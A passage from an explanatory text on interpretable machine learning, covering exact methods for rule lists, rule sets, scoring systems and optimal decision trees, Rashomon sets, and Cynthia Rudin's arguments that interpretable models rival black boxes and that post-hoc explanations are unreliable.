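CORELS saves even more work by exploiting symmetry between openings that use the same conditions in different orders. Four conditions can be ordered in 24 ways, and all 24 openings leave the same cases for later rules, so only the one with the fewest mistakes is worth extending. CORELS records the best order found for each set of conditions and drops the rest. For ten rules from 1,000 conditions, this alone cuts the maximum number of openings by a factor of about 360,000. Angelino and colleagues could not solve most problems of reasonable size without it.

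One of their tests used records of people whom New York police had stopped and then frisked or searched to predict whether the officers would find a weapon. With 46 candidate conditions and λ = 0.01, the best list predicted a weapon if the stop took place on public transport property, or if the officer reported a suspicious bulge or a suspicious object. Otherwise, it predicted no weapon.

| λ | Rules in the best list | Time to find it | Total time, including proof | Bounds computed |
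|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 70,000 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds | 7.5 million |
| 0.0025 | 6–10 | 56 seconds | 27 minutes | 150 million |

CORELS used nearly all its running time to prove that its list was the best possible. A user who only wants a good list could stop early, but would then not know whether a better one exists, as with greedy methods and samplers. If a provably best list predicts poorly, more searching won't help, and the designer needs better conditions, a smaller λ or a different kind of model. The proven best list is also a benchmark for measuring how far lists from other methods, such as greedy ones, fall short. On data about rearrest, CORELS found short lists about as accurate as COMPAS, whose users had implicitly assumed that no transparent model would be good enough.

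### From pooled blood tests to rule sets

Work on rule sets used linear programming instead. In 2013, Dmitry Malioutov and Kush Varshney, two organisers of the WHI workshops, published a method called Boolean compressed sensing. It builds on group testing, which dates from the 1940s. To find a few infected people among many, a laboratory mixes blood samples into pools and tests each pool, which is positive if anyone in it is infected. The laboratory can then work out who is infected from the pattern of positive pools, using far fewer tests than people.

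Malioutov and Varshney noticed that learning a rule has the same structure. Each training case is a pool, and the conditions it meets are the people in the pool. The case is positive if it meets any condition in the unknown rule. The learner looks for the smallest set of conditions that explains the outcomes:

minimise Σ ξᵢ + λ Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is 1 if condition j is in the rule and 0 otherwise, and ξᵢ measures the error on case i. For a positive case, the number of selected conditions it meets plus ξᵢ must be at least 1. For a negative case, ξᵢ equals the number of selected conditions it meets. This finds rules whose conditions are joined by "or". Swapping the outcomes and negating the conditions gives rules joined by "and", because "not (A and B)" means the same as "not A, or not B".

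Whole-number problems like this are hard to solve, so Malioutov and Varshney relax this one by letting each wⱼ be any fraction between 0 and 1. The result is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with many variables. They showed that under suitable assumptions the relaxed problem still returns the exact rule. When those assumptions fail, the answer may contain fractions. For example, suppose each of three positive cases meets a different pair of three conditions. The relaxed solution selects half of each condition, for a total of 1.5, although any real rule needs two conditions. Rounding the fractions then gives a rule that may not be the best one.

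At the 2016 workshop, Su and colleagues extended the approach to two-level rules, which are either rule sets (ORs of ANDs) or the reverse (ANDs of ORs). They fixed the number of rules in advance, split the problem into smaller linear programs, and solved these in turn. Dash, Günlük and Wei point out in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (2018) that this still gives only an approximate answer and requires rounding. Other recent methods mined a list of candidate rules and then chose among them, so they could not find a rule that the mining step had missed.

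### Column generation

Dash and colleagues wanted to choose from all possible rules without listing them all. With 50 yes-or-no conditions, there are about 10¹⁵ ways to join some of them with "and". The full problem, called the master problem, has one variable for each of these rules, so nobody can solve it directly unless the dataset is tiny.

The master problem minimises a count of errors. A positive case that no rule covers counts as one error. A negative case counts once for every rule that covers it, because correcting the prediction would mean removing all of those rules. The problem caps the total size of the rules instead of penalising it. A rule's size is 1 plus its number of conditions, and the total may not exceed a limit C. Dash and colleagues find a cap more natural because it gives the user direct control over how much there is to read.

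Column generation solves the relaxed version of this problem, in which rules may enter by fractions, using only a few rules at a time:

1. Start with a small collection of rules and solve the problem for these alone. This is the *restricted master problem*.
2. Read off the *dual prices*, which the solver produces along with the solution. Each positive case i has a price μᵢ, which is 1 if the current rules partly or wholly miss the case and 0 if they cover it more than once over. The cap has a price p, the amount by which the loss would fall if C rose by one unit.
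3. Solve the *pricing problem*, which searches all possible rules for the one that would improve the solution at the fastest rate.
4. If that rule would help, add it and go back to step 1. If no rule would help, the relaxed solution is the best over all rules, including the vast majority that the algorithm never wrote down.

The pricing problem looks for the rule with the lowest reduced cost:

reduced cost = negative cases covered − Σ μᵢ over positive cases covered + p × (1 + number of conditions)

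A rule can improve the solution only if this number is negative. Suppose p is 1.5, and a rule with two conditions covers 4 negative cases, 12 positive cases that the current rules miss, and 20 positive cases that they already cover twice. Its reduced cost is 4 − 12 + 1.5 × 3 = −3.5, so it is added to the collection. A rule with six conditions that covered the same cases would have a reduced cost of 4 − 12 + 1.5 × 7 = 2.5, so it would not be added. Here p has the same role as λ in the penalised objective, but the solver calculates p from the cap.

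At the end, the algorithm solves the restricted problem again with whole numbers, which gives a usable rule set. No rule set can have a lower loss than the relaxed optimum, because letting rules enter by fractions can only lower the loss. If the relaxed optimum is 41.3 and losses are whole numbers, every rule set has a loss of at least 42, so one with a loss of 44 is at most 2 away from the best.

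If the process stops early, it still gives a weaker guarantee, a lower bound on the minimum loss. Every rule uses at least 2 of the C units allowed, so a rule set can contain at most C/2 rules, and each missing rule can lower the loss by at most the size of the best reduced cost. If C is 20, the current relaxed loss is 40 and the best reduced cost is −0.5, the true minimum is at least 40 − 10 × 0.5 = 35.

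In practice, these guarantees hold only for small datasets, with up to a couple of thousand cases and a few hundred conditions. On larger datasets, the pricing problem is too hard to solve in the time available. Dash and colleagues then give it a time limit, run it on random samples of cases and conditions, and fall back on a greedy search for rules with up to five conditions. The result may be good, but the guarantees no longer apply.

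They compared their method with Bayesian rule sets and two algorithms from Su and colleagues on 15 public datasets. Each method has a setting that trades accuracy for simplicity, and they varied it to plot a curve of one against the other. Column generation had the best curve on 7 of the 15 datasets, while each rival had the best or joint best on one or two. In a second experiment they tuned the methods for accuracy alone and added others, including the greedy rule learner RIPPER. The table shows results for five of the datasets, with the size of each rule set (rules plus conditions) in brackets.

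| Dataset | Column generation | RIPPER | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100.0% (32) | 98.2% (33) | 98.8% |
| Heart disease | 78.9% (11) | 79.3% (16) | 82.5% |
| Bank marketing | 90.0% (10) | 89.9% (56) | 88.7% |
| Adult income | 83.5% (88) | 83.6% (133) | 84.7% |
| Magic telescope | 85.3% (93) | 84.5% (177) | 86.6% |

Column generation won about as often as it lost against RIPPER, and was never more than one percentage point less accurate. Its models were smaller, most clearly on the bank data, where it matched RIPPER's accuracy with a rule set less than a fifth as long. The random forest was more accurate on 10 of the 15 datasets, by up to 3.6 points, and less accurate on the other five.

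RIPPER dates from the 1990s, but it is a good baseline for these results because it was still among the most accurate rule learners in 2018. The results support the claim that better search yields smaller models more strongly than the claim that it yields more accurate ones. Tuning for accuracy also produced some rule sets that few people would call readable, such as the income model, which has 88 rules and conditions.

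### Scoring systems

The usual way to build a scoring system such as CHADS₂ from data is to fit a logistic regression, keep the largest coefficients and round them to whole-number points. Rounding each coefficient separately can badly distort the model's predictions. Suppose three symptoms each have a coefficient of 0.4. All three round to zero, so a patient with every symptom gets no points, although the original model would add 1.2 to the log odds, more than tripling the odds. If the symptoms usually occur together, giving one point to one of them would come much closer to the original model. Multiplying all the coefficients by a constant before rounding helps in this case, but it makes the points larger, and the rounded model may still not be the best one with points of that size.

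Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin developed RiskSLIM (Risk-calibrated Supersparse Linear Integer Models) to search the whole-number models directly. It minimises

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ · scoreᵢ)) + λ × (number of features with nonzero points)

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 for the two outcomes and scoreᵢ is the patient's total, including a constant. The first term is the loss that logistic regression uses. It replaces the error rate because a doctor usually wants a risk and not a yes or no. The points must be whole numbers in a small range, such as −5 to 5.

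The allowed models form an *integer lattice*, a grid with one position for every combination of whole-number point values. Ten features with 11 possible point values each give about 26 billion combinations. RiskSLIM uses *cutting planes* to avoid checking them all. The logistic loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so a flat surface that touches the bowl at one place lies on or below it everywhere. Suppose giving a feature 1 point produces a loss of 0.50, and the loss is falling there at a rate of 0.10 per point. Giving the feature 3 points then cannot bring the loss below 0.30. If another model already has an objective of 0.29, the algorithm can reject 3 points without going through the data.

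Each such surface is a cut, and many cuts together form a faceted bowl underneath the real one. The solver finds the best whole-number model on the faceted bowl, computes the true loss there, and adds a new cut at that point. The remaining gap is the difference between the best true objective found and the lowest one the cuts still allow. In the standard version of the method, every round solves a new whole-number problem, and these get harder as cuts accumulate. Ustun and Rudin instead run a single branch-and-bound search and add a cut whenever it reaches a new point on the lattice. Only computing the cuts uses the full data, so the method scales well with the number of patients but less well with the number of features.

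Neurologists have used RiskSLIM to build 2HELPS2B, a score for the risk of seizures in hospital patients. It has six items, five from a recording of brain activity and one from the patient's history. One item is worth two points and the others one each.

Angelino and colleagues report a case in which rounding a model's coefficients left its users with few options. Other researchers had reduced a regression with 7,705 variables to three features, again to predict which police stops would turn up a weapon, and had rounded the coefficients to 3, 1 and 1. An officer adds the points and searches if the total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 1, officers would search in over 30% of the recorded stops, but with any higher threshold they would find less than 25% of the weapons. Rule lists from CORELS found at least 40% of the weapons with searches in well under 25% of stops. This comparison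 doesn't isolate the effect of rounding, because the lists could use other features, some of them about location.

### Optimal decision trees

For trees, the usual penalty is λ for every leaf, or else a limit on depth, the number of questions in a row. The fastest exact methods use dynamic programming. Once the first question divides the cases into two groups, the best subtree for one group does not depend on the subtree for the other. If V(A, d) is the smallest number of errors that a tree of depth d can make on a group of cases A, then

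V(A, d) = the smaller of:
- the errors from giving all of A the same prediction
- the minimum over questions f of V(A_yes, d − 1) + V(A_no, d − 1)

The same groups come up repeatedly. For example, patients over 60 with diabetes form one group whether the tree splits on age or diabetes first, so the algorithm solves the problem for this group once and stores the answer. It also uses bounds, as CORELS does. If one branch alone makes more errors than the best complete tree so far, the algorithm doesn't need to examine the other branch.

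Searching for the last two levels of a tree takes most of the computation, and a shortcut by Emir Demirović and others makes it much faster. The algorithm counts how many positive and negative cases have each feature and each pair of features, then finds the remaining counts by subtraction. If 300 positive cases have high blood pressure and 120 of them also have diabetes, then 180 have high blood pressure without diabetes. These counts are enough to score every tree of depth two without dividing up the data again. Arslan and colleagues use the same shortcut to list near-optimal trees as well as the best one. They report that recent methods typically find the best small tree for a real dataset in seconds.

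Running time still rises steeply with depth. *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (Tu and Fan, 2026) gives a formula for the largest number of groups the search might have to consider. For 100 yes-or-no questions, this maximum is about 20,000 at depth 2, 1.3 million at depth 3, 64 million at depth 4 and 2.5 billion at depth 5.

Researchers ran an exact method, STreeD, on five datasets with between 10,459 and 786,363 cases and between 230 and 758 yes-or-no features. Each run had ten minutes on a powerful desktop computer. They also tested their own method, Adaptive STreeD, which considers at most 20 features at a time. It finds the best tree using those features, keeps the ones the tree uses, and swaps the others for new candidates. With so few features, many cases become identical, and the algorithm stores each distinct case once with a count. This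 merging alone made the search up to 121 times faster.

| Maximum depth | STreeD, all features (median) | Adaptive STreeD (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 98 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 4 | 607 seconds, many runs cut off | 18 seconds |
| 5 | no tree in time | 42 seconds |
| 6 | no tree in time | 95 seconds |
| 7 | no tree in time | 224 seconds |

The adaptive method cannot prove that its tree is optimal, since a better tree might use a combination of features that it never tried. The loss in accuracy seems small where Tu and Fan could check it. At depths 2 to 4, the method's training accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of STreeD's in 60 of 75 comparisons.

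Zou, Mao and colleagues (2026) go further in the same direction in *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees*. They search carefully for the question at the top of each subtree but use CART to estimate how well the levels below it could do. This lets them train trees of depth 8 on up to 60 million cases. On eight datasets with more than 10,000 cases, their trees were on average 3.66% more accurate on new cases than CART's. The method guarantees the best tree only at depth 2. At depth 3, its training accuracy was 0.58% below the optimum on the 42 small datasets where an exact method finished.

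### What a proof of optimality leaves open

Most of these methods accept only yes-or-no conditions, so someone must first divide features such as age or income into ranges. Using many ranges makes the problem much larger. Tu and Fan allowed up to 100 per feature, which turned the 23 features of one credit dataset into 758. Dash and colleagues used only nine cut-offs per feature, one at each tenth of the data, but cut-offs this coarse may miss an important threshold. Either way, the proof of optimality covers only the conditions the designer supplied, so a greedy tree that can choose any threshold may beat an "optimal" tree that can't.

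Some newer methods work with the original numbers. Zou and colleagues use the fact that moving a threshold past m cases changes the smallest possible number of errors by at most m. Suppose the best tree that first splits patients at age 50 makes 100 errors, and the algorithm has already found a tree that makes 80. It can skip every other age that would move 20 patients or fewer to the other side, because none of them could give fewer than 80 errors. Exact methods of this kind have so far handled trees of about depth 3. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) warns that stopping dynamic programming early tends to leave an incomplete or lopsided tree that may be worse than a greedy one.

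A more basic objection is that the model that does best on the training data may not do best on new data. In Tu and Fan's results, average training accuracy rose from 80.1% at depth 4 to 81.0% at depth 7, but accuracy on new cases peaked at depth 3 for two datasets, depth 4 for two others and depth 5 for the last. Limiting size is the main protection against this, and very small models have little room to memorise. When Angelino and colleagues predicted rearrest, their models' average training accuracy was never more than about one percentage point above the test accuracy. Larger models are also less stable. With a large λ, CORELS found nearly the same rules whichever tenth of the data the researchers held back, but the lists varied more as λ fell.

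The choice of λ, or of the cap C, is therefore very important, and no optimality proof covers it. On the heart disease data, the best setting for column generation reached 81.3% accuracy on test cases. When Dash and colleagues chose the setting from the training data alone, as any real user must, accuracy was only 78.9%, below the 81.6% of greedy CART. With 299 patients, the estimates were too noisy to pick the right size.

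The long running times of exact methods on deep trees matter less to someone who wants a readable model. A tree of depth 4 can have up to 16 leaves, and one of depth 8 up to 256, so exact methods run out of time at about the size where readers would start to struggle anyway. They are less useful when a problem needs a large tree, but such a tree is also much less interpretable.

An optimal model can still contain patterns that are unsafe to act on. An exact search of the pneumonia records would include the asthma rule whenever it lowered the training error by more than λ. Angelino and colleagues caution that their lists only predict, and that policymakers should not treat them as causal. But a doctor who spots such a rule in a short list can forbid it and run the search again. Because both searches are exact, the difference between the two scores is exactly how much forbidding the rule worsens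 the best possible score on the training data.

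## Do interpretable models have to be less accurate?

Exact search can find the best short rule list or small tree for a dataset, but even the best readable model might still predict less accurately than a black box. Many researchers expect this. In 2016 DARPA, the American military's research agency, included a chart in its call for research on explainable AI that showed methods becoming less accurate as they become easier to explain, from deep learning to decision trees.

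Rudin calls it a myth that such a trade-off must exist and points out that the chart was not based on data. Its axes have no units, so nobody could check it. A real experiment would also have to choose its methods fairly. Comparing CART, a tree learner from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 would measure three decades of progress in algorithms as well as any accuracy lost to readability. Anyone can also create an artificial trade-off by deleting parts of a complex model until its accuracy drops.

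These objections discredit the chart, but they don't rule out a trade-off. Rudin's claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as tables with columns for age or missed payments. On such data, she argues, logistic regression and rule lists often predict about as well as deep networks, random forests and boosted trees (sums of many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it). *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) makes a bolder claim, that one can "pretty much always" find an accurate interpretable model, even where deep networks are in use.

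One kind of trade-off is certain. A family that contains all small trees and many larger models can always fit the training data at least as well as the small trees alone. The dispute is about new cases, where a large family has a handicap. Rudin and Carlson explain it with a standard result. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in a family of |F| models satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[ (log |F| + log(1/δ)) / 2n ]

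where n is the number of training cases. With 5,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 4 percentage points for a family of a million models and 15 points for a family of 10¹⁰⁰. The larger family has to fit the training data 11 points better to earn the same guarantee. The formula gives a worst case, and large families often do much better than it promises, so it explains how a simple model can win but not how often.

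### Rearrest in Broward County

Rudin's best-known example is a rule list that CORELS, the exact search method, learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is 18–20 and male, predict arrest.
- Else if the person is 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Else if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
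- Else predict no arrest.

COMPAS, the commercial score, uses more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that COMPAS and the short list have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on the Broward County data. The short list may do better in practice, because people make mistakes when they fill in forms. If 1% of entries are wrong and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

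COMPAS is a weak benchmark, however. Experts designed it by hand, and it seems to be opaque because it is secret, not because it is complex. The comparison shows that a long, secret questionnaire has no measurable advantage over three rules, but it does not compare a readable model with a complicated one that an algorithm learned from data. COMPAS is also easy to match. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed in 2018 that a linear model using only age and past convictions did as well, and so did people with no legal training whom they recruited online. Rudin has better evidence in two other studies of rearrest, which found that standard and interpretable learning methods were about equally accurate. One of these studies covered many types of crime.

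### The New York power grid

Rudin came to the subject through a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text trouble tickets, records of cables going back to the 1890s and reports from a new inspection programme. On any fixed version of the dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team improved performance much more by reading the models, noticing what looked wrong, and reworking the data. They corrected errors and discovered that some of their assumptions about how the data arose were false. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse ones with meaningful features.

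If this is typical, experiments on fixed datasets miss the main benefit of readable models, which is that people can use them to find and fix problems in the data. But the grid project had no comparison group. A second team might have cleaned the data just as well using a black box and post-hoc explanations, and Rudin does not say how large the improvement from reworking the data was.

### Additive models and boosted trees

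Generalised additive models, such as Caruana's pneumonia model, are the most accurate interpretable models on many tabular datasets. Statisticians introduced them in the 1980s, with a smooth curve for each feature. Caruana and his colleagues fit the curves by boosting instead. The algorithm repeatedly cycles through the features, adding a small tree for each that uses only that feature. All the trees for age add up to one step-shaped graph of age. A second stage does the same for selected pairs of features.

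Ordinary boosted trees use almost the same procedure but let each tree combine several features, so they can learn that a drug is dangerous only for patients who are old, have kidney disease and take a second drug. An additive model with pairwise terms can only approximate this pattern. How much accuracy it loses depends on how much such three-way patterns matter, and in medical records they often seem to matter little. In Caruana's pneumonia study, the additive model had an AUC of 0.857 and boosted trees had 0.849. For predicting which patients would return to hospital, both scored about 0.78, though the additive model for that task had over 4,000 terms.

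Credit scoring gave a similar result. In 2018 FICO, the American credit-scoring company, asked entrants in a competition to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. The organisers did not ask for an interpretable model because they did not expect one to be possible. A team including Rudin submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and won one of the prizes. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed no differently from black boxes on these data.

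### The Rashomon set

These are individual cases, and most come from people who build readable models. Rudin also offers a general reason to expect more of them. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a family F as

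R(F, θ) = { f in F : loss(f) ≤ loss(best model in F) + θ }

Loss here is measured on the training data. If the best model gets 20% of cases wrong and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model with an error of 21% or less. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the model family that belongs to the set.

The argument is that when the Rashomon set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model, which is then both readable and accurate. Suppose every model in a complex family has a simple one within distance d, where distance measures how differently two models predict. If the Rashomon set contains some model in that family and every model within distance d of it, then it must contain a simple model. Size alone is not enough, because a large set could consist of scattered models or thin strands that run between the simple ones.

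Semenova and colleagues prove that simple, accurate models exist under assumptions about how closely one family of models can approximate another. Nobody has proved that real datasets satisfy these assumptions for the forms that people find readable, such as a list of five rules. Even a "large" set of accurate models can be a tiny fraction of its family. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites examples that make up only about 10⁻³⁷ per cent. Such a set can still hold millions of models, but researchers have to find them among the rest of the family.

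The 2019 paper also reports experiments on 52 public datasets, 38 with categories to predict and 14 with quantities. The models grew steadily more complex, with deeper trees for categories and higher-degree polynomials for quantities. In every case, the training error fell at first while the Rashomon ratio stayed level or grew. Beyond some point, the error barely improved and the ratio shrank. A moderately simple model thus fitted almost as well as the most complex one of its type. However, these experiments compared trees with deeper trees, not with boosted ensembles of hundreds of trees.

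Semenova and colleagues suggest an easy test based on this work. An analyst can run several standard algorithms before starting a long search for a readable model. If they all score about the same, the Rashomon set may well be large, and the search is more likely to succeed. If boosted trees score much higher than the rest, success is less likely.

### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

Whether a person will be rearrested depends partly on events that no database records, such as whether they find a job. Outcomes like this are noisy, meaning that people with identical features often have different outcomes. Suppose a model's error is e, and chance then flips each outcome with probability ρ. Its error becomes

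e′ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

With ρ = 0.2, one model's error rises from 10% to 26%, and another's rises from 11.5% to 26.9%. The gap between them narrows from 1.5 points to 0.9. If the tolerance θ is one point, this brings the second model into the Rashomon set.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe a longer process by which noise leads to simple models. Noise makes each model's loss more variable. For a model with error e, the variance of the loss is e(1 − e), so in the example it rises from 0.09 to 0.19. They prove that several kinds of noise increase this variance, including noise that affects some groups of people more than others.

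Higher variance makes training error a less reliable guide to performance on new cases. For all models that are nearly the best on the whole population, they prove that with probability 1 − δ

true error − training error ≤ (2/3n) log(N/δ) + √[ (2σ²/n) log(N/δ) ]

where N is the number of such models and σ² is the largest variance among them. With 1,000 cases, a million models and δ = 0.05, raising the variance from 0.09 to 0.19 raises this limit from about 6.6 points to 9.2. A higher limit does not prove that the gap itself grows, but it makes a larger gap more likely.

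Next, an analyst who sees a model do well in training and badly in validation will usually switch to a simpler family of models. The researchers simulated this on four datasets by using cross-validation to set the depth of CART trees. As they added noise, the selected trees became shallower. Finally, the simpler family has a larger Rashomon ratio than the original one. The researchers found this on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

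The path is a good explanation of why simple models do so well on data about people. Semenova and colleagues cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets are noisy. But the argument is weaker for large datasets. Under the formula, increasing the number of cases from 1,000 to 100,000 lowers the limit in the noisy example from 9.2 points to 0.8, so a complex model is much less likely to fit noise. The ratio in the last step also grows partly because the simpler family has fewer models in total. A high ratio means that good models are common within that family, but the analyst still needs validation scores to show that they are as good as the complex ones.

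### Listing every good tree

Researchers can now list the Rashomon set for small decision trees. A doctor who distrusts the asthma rule could search the list for an equally accurate tree without it. This is difficult because a Rashomon set may contain more than 10¹² trees, even with only ten features and a depth of four.

TreeFARMS, published in 2022, was the first method to list the whole set for sparse trees, but it lists the trees in no particular order. A user who stops it early cannot know whether the best trees are among those found. SORTD, from Arslan and colleagues, lists them from best to worst. For each group of cases, it keeps a list of subtrees sorted by score, where lower is better. Suppose a question splits the cases into two groups. The best subtrees for the left group score 0.10 and 0.40, and those for the right group score 0.10 and 0.32. The best combination scores 0.10 +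 0.10 = 0.20. The next candidates score 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42 and 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50, so SORTD returns the one scoring 0.42 and keeps the other for later.

In tests by Arslan and colleagues, SORTD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS and used as little as a tenth of the memory. On 26 of 29 datasets, the 100 best trees gave nearly the same five most important features as the 10,000 best, so a short list is often enough. *REALITrees* (Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) uses SORTD to decide which cases a human should label next. After each new label, it lists the good trees again and picks the case on which those trees disagree most.

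PRAXIS, from Heile and colleagues, runs faster but is not guaranteed to find every good tree. Before exploring a question, it uses a fast approximate method to build one good subtree on each side. If the two subtrees together make more errors than the budget allows, it drops the question. With a budget of 100 errors, it would drop a question whose quick subtrees make 60 and 45, even if a slower search could have cut the 60 to 50 and met the budget. It can still check that every tree it returns is within the budget.

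| Dataset | Cases | Yes-or-no features | TreeFARMS | SORTD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 s, 3.7 GB | 7 s, 0.16 GB | 0.09 s, 0.13 GB |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 553 s, 28 GB | 683 s, 1.1 GB | 0.8 s, 0.29 GB |
| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | did not finish | 18 hours, 14 GB | 26 s, 0.25 GB |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | did not finish | 34 hours, 22 GB | 35 s, 0.28 GB |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | did not finish | did not finish | 40 min, 22 GB |

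In these runs, Heile and colleagues allowed trees of depth five and gave each method 90 hours and 200 GB of memory. At best, PRAXIS was about 1,000 times faster than SORTD and 100,000 times faster than TreeFARMS. SORTD's lead over TreeFARMS was less consistent. TreeFARMS finished on only four of the 24 datasets they highlight, but it was faster than SORTD on three of those. Where an exact method could supply the full set of trees for comparison, which none could for Higgs, PRAXIS found at least 98% of them on average.

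All three methods list only small trees, so they cannot show whether any small tree is as accurate as a boosted ensemble. To find out, an analyst would also have to train the ensemble and compare its accuracy on new cases with that of the best listed trees.

### What a tighter form costs

*Falling trees* can be used to measure how much accuracy a model loses when its form is restricted. They extend falling rule lists, in which the risk drops with every rule. In a falling tree, if one answer to a question leads to a prediction and the other leads to more questions, the risk for that prediction must be at least as high as any risk reached through those further questions. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAVITree, an exact method that lists all the good falling trees. The user sets a penalty for branching, and a high enough penalty turns every tree into a falling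 rule list.

The restriction helps the search. If the last prediction above had a risk of 40%, GRAVITree can reject any question that would create a group in which 50% have the outcome, because some prediction within that group would have to be at least 50%. The paper's main results do not claim that GRAVITree is faster or uses less memory than other methods, so its contribution is the new form of model. Babbar and colleagues compared test errors on about 20 datasets, including these six:

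| Dataset | Falling rule lists | Falling trees | Ordinary small trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeaway coupons | 34.2% | 37.1% | 39.5% |
| COMPAS | 34.9% | 33.1% | 33.0% |
| Breast cancer | 8.1% | 7.0% | 6.9% |
| Adult income | 29.0% | 20.4% | 22.7% |
| Mushrooms | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| Car evaluation | 37.6% | 14.1% | 14.1% |

Each figure is an average over all the good models the method found. The rule lists had only one condition per rule, an unusually tight restriction, and the ordinary trees came from TreeFARMS, which uses a different penalty. Even so, the table supports the argument about noise. On COMPAS, where every method gets about a third of cases wrong, the tightest form loses two points of accuracy. On takeaway coupons, it predicts best. It loses far more accuracy on car evaluation, where the outcomes follow fixed rules and contain no noise. The breast cancer data are an exception,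 with few errors but little difference between the forms.

A readable model can be accurate even when the data have little noise, but its form has to suit the pattern. Bayesian Rule Lists could solve tic-tac-toe because each way to win can be written as a rule, but lists with only one condition per rule could not.

### Where black boxes lead

Images and sound are the clearest exceptions to Rudin's claim, and she accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision. A pixel means nothing by itself, so the model has to construct its own features. Labels are also much less noisy than in data about people, since almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a dog, and training sets are often huge. The argument from noise is weakest under these conditions. Free text is similar, and no short rule list can translate a letter. Rudin replies that designers can build some interpretability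 into a neural network. Some networks compare parts of a picture with known examples, and she reports that they are about as accurate as the networks they came from, though they are much harder to read than a rule list.

The most accurate methods for tabular data are usually still black boxes, though not always deep networks. Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues found in 2022 that ensembles of trees beat neural networks on medium-sized tables. Researchers have since trained networks such as TabPFN on millions of artificial tables so that the networks can make predictions for a new table without further training. TabPFN's developers reported in 2025 that it beat tuned boosted trees on datasets with up to 10,000 cases. In TabArena, a 2025 benchmark of 51 tables, boosted trees remained strong, pretrained networks did best on small datasets, and combinations of several kinds of model did best overall.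 An additive model of Caruana's type ranked below the leading boosted trees.

Such rankings count how often one method beats another, and a method can win on most datasets by a tiny margin. Comparisons that measure the margin suggest a real but modest gap. Random forests beat the rule sets of Dash and colleagues by at most 3.6 percentage points, and the single stroke list by about 0.02 in AUC. Rudin argues that published gaps are probably exaggerated, because reviewers reject papers that report small gains and researchers tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with, but these biases affect papers on readable models just as much.

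Readable models also take more work. Someone has to decide what readable means for the task, construct meaningful features and solve a harder optimisation problem. Rudin concedes that a black box is much easier to use on clean, complete data, and that many organisations have no analysts who could build a readable model. She thinks the extra time is worth spending to avoid a flawed model when the stakes are high. Better software reduces the effort somewhat. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand before using RiskSLIM, the exact method for such scores.

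### Which claim holds for which data

Rudin's claim is strongest for tabular data about people, where the features are meaningful and the outcomes, such as rearrest, loan default or hospital readmission, are noisy. On such data, a good interpretable model is usually within a few percentage points of the best black box in accuracy, and is sometimes more accurate. Whether a few points matter depends on the use. For a lender with a million applications, one point is 10,000 decisions, but a hospital may accept a one-point loss in accuracy to be able to find other misleading patterns like the asthma rule.

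A model whose form doesn't suit the data can be much less accurate when the features largely determine the outcome, or when there are enough cases to learn complicated patterns. Additive models and larger trees may recover most of the lost accuracy, but they are harder to understand as a whole. Sparse models are less accurate on raw images, sound and text, as the traditional belief in a trade-off holds.

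No theory yet predicts the gap in accuracy between interpretable and black-box models for a particular dataset, so somebody has to measure it. Rudin proposes that any organisation introducing a black box for important decisions should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. The organisation would then have to try those methods, and anyone affected could judge whether the difference in accuracy justified using a black box.

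## Why do critics say post-hoc explanations cannot be trusted?

If a black box predicts slightly better than any interpretable model, an organisation could keep the black box and explain its decisions afterwards. Rudin thinks the extra accuracy is not worth it when the decisions concern bail, loans or medical treatment, because the explanations are unreliable. Some steps of her argument are much stronger than others.

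### "Explanations must be wrong"

Rudin argues that if an explanation reproduced everything the black box does, it would be an understandable model with the same predictions, and nobody would need the black box. Any explanation used alongside a black box must therefore differ from it somewhere.

This is true of a global surrogate, which tries to imitate the model on every case, but not of an explanation that covers only part of the model's behaviour. In the earlier lender example, the anchor was "has a job", and having a job is enough for approval. The rule omits what happens to people without a job, so it could not replace the lender's formula, but a partial summary can still be true and useful.

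Rudin also argues that a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. In a court with 10,000 defendants, 1,000 would get an explanation of a prediction the black box did not make. If people can't tell which explanations are wrong, she says, they can't trust the explanations or the black box. Anyone who can run both models can see where their outputs differ and discard the surrogate's explanations in those cases, but a defendant who receives only the explanation can't. This check also doesn't help with the other 9,000 cases, where the surrogate's output matches the black box's but may have been reached in a different way.

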